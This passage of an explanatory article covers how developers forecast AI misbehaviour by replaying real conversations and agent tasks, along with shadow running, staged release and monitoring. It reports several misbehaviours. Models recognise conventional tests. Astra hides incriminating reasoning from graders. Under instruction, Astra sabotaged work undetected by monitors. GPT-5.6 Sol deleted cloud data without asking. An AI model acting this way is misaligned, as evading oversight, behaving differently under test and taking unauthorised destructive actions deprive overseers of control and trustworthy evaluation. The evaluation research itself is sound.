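Only the conversations change in the first factor on the right, so it measures the effect of using old ones. The second compares replay with real use on conversations from the same period, so it measures how realistic the replay is. The two errors can partly or fully cancel. For example, if old conversations double the rate and an unrealistic replay halves it, the forecast will be right by luck.

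The largest errors came mostly from the replay. With a perfectly realistic replay, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they did not use ChatGPT's serving software to generate the replies. They say they have since corrected this.

A shop can run part of this check before release by replaying its current assistant on that assistant's own conversations. If the assistant invented an order number in 1% of its recorded replies but does so in only 0.2% when replayed, the replay is missing something. For example, the order database may have always been available in the replay but not in real use. The shop should find the cause before it trusts any forecast for the new model.

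Using old conversations mattered less in this study, though the researchers warn that a major new feature could change what people ask. In a typical category, rates varied more from week to week under the same model than from one model to the next. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions during those weeks, which may explain some of the weekly variation. The researchers drew conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones might have worked better.

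### Whether a replay looks like a test

Replayed conversations begin with real people's messages, so they should contain few of the artificial details that can make a model behave differently in a test. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 by comparing real conversations, replayed ones and several conventional tests, including exam questions, programming tasks and invented situations designed to elicit deception.

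| Measure | Real use | Replay | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, when asked, calls the conversation a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The reasoning discusses grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

The differences between replay and conventional tests are too large to be due to chance. In the conventional tests, the model mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named `solution.py`.

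However, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations in this check. In an actual forecast, the candidate continues conversations that contain an older model's replies, and Li and colleagues found that the style of an AI's replies can affect whether a model takes a conversation for real use. When GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's conversations, its reasoning mentioned a test in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies, close to the 2.2 in real use. This suggests that the older model's replies made little difference here, although a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

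### Replaying agents that use tools

Replay is harder for a coding agent, which may read files, run programs and send requests to other computers hundreds of times in one task. The files may have changed since the recording. An unreleased model with access to live systems could also cause the damage the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 recorded tasks in which OpenAI's employees had used its coding agent, Codex. GPT-5.5 redid the last part of each task, and GPT-5.4 supplied the tools' responses. To make these realistic, it could use four sources:

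- the original recording, including any tool failures
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of earlier tool requests and responses
- network services that it could read but not change

A judge, also based on GPT-5.4, was then given the real and simulated versions side by side and had to pick the real one. It wrongly chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the extra sources and 49.5% of the time with all of them, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

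That shows only that this judge couldn't tell the versions apart. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later model, describes the same kind of comparison, in which GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of its series, was both agent and judge. The judge chose the simulated version 42% of the time. The newer judge may have noticed flaws that GPT-5.4 missed, or the newer agent may have taken paths where the recordings helped less.

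A more direct check is to compare the rate of misbehaviour in replay with the rate in the original recordings. When GPT-5.4 redid its own Codex tasks, the rates roughly matched. This is encouraging, but the sample included only tasks for which OpenAI had a complete copy of the code. The shop's assistant has only a few tools, which would make it easier to replay, but the shop would still need each order record as it was when the customer wrote.

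### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has continued to publish replay forecasts but has provided less evidence of their accuracy than it could have. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives forecasts for ChatGPT and for employees' coding tasks, and describes the method as experimental and sometimes significantly biased. When GPT-5.6 came out in July 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts for ChatGPT because it had changed the replay software too much. A developer could avoid this problem by keeping the old software and graders until it has checked the forecast, even if it uses newer ones for the next model.

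For the GPT-5.6 report, OpenAI also changed its comparison by replaying both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on GPT-5.5's conversations and comparing the two replays. If an unrealistic replay halves the rate of a fault for both models, the ratio between their rates is still right, but the ratio will be wrong if the replay affects one model more than the other. When OpenAI compared GPT-5.5's replay with its real conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for other misbehaviour.

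The coding forecast got at least a rough check. Replay suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often act in seriously unwanted ways, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Monitoring of employees' use showed an increase of similar size. Some of the replayed tasks came from employees' work with an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the check partly involved the same users and similar tasks.

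The most recent result depends heavily on the graders. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 Codex tasks, Astra got about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI's graders for coding tasks have relied on that reasoning, so part of the fall could be misbehaviour they now miss. Astra also did better on OpenAI's other alignment tests, which makes it less likely that missed misbehaviour explains the whole difference.

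### Using old public conversations

Outside researchers can't see ChatGPT's private traffic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether they could instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to the release of their chats.

Sheahan and Carroll, who also work at OpenAI, took about 100,000 of these conversations and had five newer OpenAI models each write a new final reply. They compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates in ChatGPT. The estimates were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. An auditor could use such estimates to tell common faults from rare ones, but not to check whether a developer had met a limit of, say, ten faults per 100,000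 replies.

Recent private conversations gave better forecasts than WildChat. For the three models in both studies, Williams and colleagues report that forecasts were off by an average factor of 1.75 with recent traffic and 2.44 with WildChat. Forecasts based on WildChat identified the better of two models in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The estimates were much worse for six categories related to agents' work, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. They must have calculated this figure differently from their average 3.6-fold error for all eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, which include these six. Larger errors in these categories are still plausible, because WildChat consists mostly of short chats and about two thirds of the sample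 had at most two user messages.

Outside auditors usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. When the grader saw only the replies and tool use, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. For concealed uncertainty, the error roughly tripled, because the grader could no longer compare what the model told the user with its reasoning.

### Agreement with a synthetic audit

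Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. Each model answered 10,000 prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each answer contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool. Petri generates entirely synthetic, multi-turn conversations designed to draw out serious misbehaviour, such as deceiving users or undermining oversight.

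The two methods ranked the models in almost the same order, agreeing on 53 of the 55 pairs, with a Spearman correlation of 0.973. This is surprising because WildChat contains mostly ordinary requests, and about 3% of the sampled conversations were just a greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between the rankings. Behaviour in ordinary conversations may reflect a general tendency that also affects what a model does when the stakes are high. In that case, both tests would give some evidence about serious misbehaviour. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend largely on common faults, such as making things up or complying too readily. The rankings would then agree because both tests measure general quality, and neither would give much evidence about rare and serious failures. The researchers don't know which explanation is right. Comparing the models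 separately on Petri's most serious scenarios would help to decide.

Other facts make the agreement somewhat less convincing. Newer models tended to do better on both tests, and any two tests that reward general progress would produce similar rankings. The researchers had to infer some of the model names in the Petri results from release dates. They also acknowledge that their judge, an OpenAI model, may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave nearly the same order, but it was also an OpenAI model.

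Even a perfect match wouldn't show that either test gives the right order for real use. Sheahan and Carroll had no private traffic to compare with for the other companies' models.

### Shadow running

A shop can reduce the errors of replay by testing on messages as they arrive. In *shadow running*, it sends each live message to both the current assistant and the new one but shows customers only the current one's reply. The messages are always up to date, and the new assistant can run on the servers and databases it will use after launch. This can reveal problems that a replay on separate software would miss, such as slow responses and missing permissions.

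The shop has to stop the new assistant from paying refunds, sending emails or changing records, because otherwise a customer could get the same refund from both assistants. The shop can let the new assistant read the order database and simulate the payment system's response when the assistant tries to pay, but this won't reveal faults that depend on how the real payment system responds.

The comparison is also fairly precise because both assistants answer the same messages. But customers never see the new assistant's replies, so shadow running can't show whether a new question from it would confuse them or make them give up.

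### Staged release

To learn how customers react, the shop has to let some of them use the new assistant. In a *staged release*, it starts with a small share of customers, perhaps 5%, and increases the share if the results are good. It should choose these customers at random rather than ask for volunteers, and assign each customer, rather than each message, to one assistant so that nobody switches halfway through a conversation.

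The shop should decide beforehand what result would make it stop the staged release, such as a success rate three percentage points below the current assistant's. Rare faults can take longer to appear than most staged releases last. If the shop gets 2,000 refund requests a day and 5% go to the new assistant, a double refund that happens once in 2,000 requests would occur about once in 20 days. The shop would need about 60 days for a 95% chance of seeing one. It would find this fault much sooner by planting payment time-outs in a test fixture.

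*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents in simulation and then with real customers. Developers first run a new version in simulated conversations, and a batch of 100 takes under ten minutes. In these conversations, tools that change records return simulated answers. The simulation has caught failed tool requests and a server set up without the component that reads them. Versions that pass go on to live evaluation, and the bank decides whether to deploy them based on results with real customers. Most of the engineering work went into connecting the simulation to the bank's systems and keeping the two consistent.

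OpenAI also stages releases internally. It required the Astra model to pass alignment tests and then go through a period of restricted use before more employees could use it as a coding agent.

### Monitoring after release

Monitoring covers what a short trial can't, such as rare faults, seasonal requests and new ways of using the product. It also provides the actual fault rates needed to check the forecast. The shop should run the graders from the replay on a random sample of real conversations and record, for each fault, the forecast rate, the actual rate and whether the rate moved in the forecast direction. Since rates can vary a lot from week to week, it should compare several weeks before and after the change. It should also have employees label some of the new conversations to check the graders.

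A weekly sample is too slow for faults that can do harm immediately. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's work with tools, inside the company and for outside users. Its internal system alerts staff, who can stop the work. But in tests that instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes carried out sabotage without the internal monitors detecting it. The shop has a simpler safeguard against its own worst fault, because its payment system can refuse any second refund for the same item, whether or not a monitor detects the assistant's mistake.

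### Replications and criticism since June 2026

As of early October 2026, no other developer appears to have published a replication of Deployment Simulation, and there is no detailed independent criticism of it either. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* explains the method and its limits but relies on OpenAI's own account. It attributes the 54% success rate of Challenging Prompts to "standard tests", after describing most such tests as handwritten, synthetic or deliberately tricky. A reader could easily conclude that replay had forecast better than synthetic tests, a comparison OpenAI didn't make.

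In a useful replication, a company with different users would register its forecasts before release and leave them unchanged. It would also test for the same faults with synthetic data, and compare both methods' forecasts with a baseline forecast of no change.
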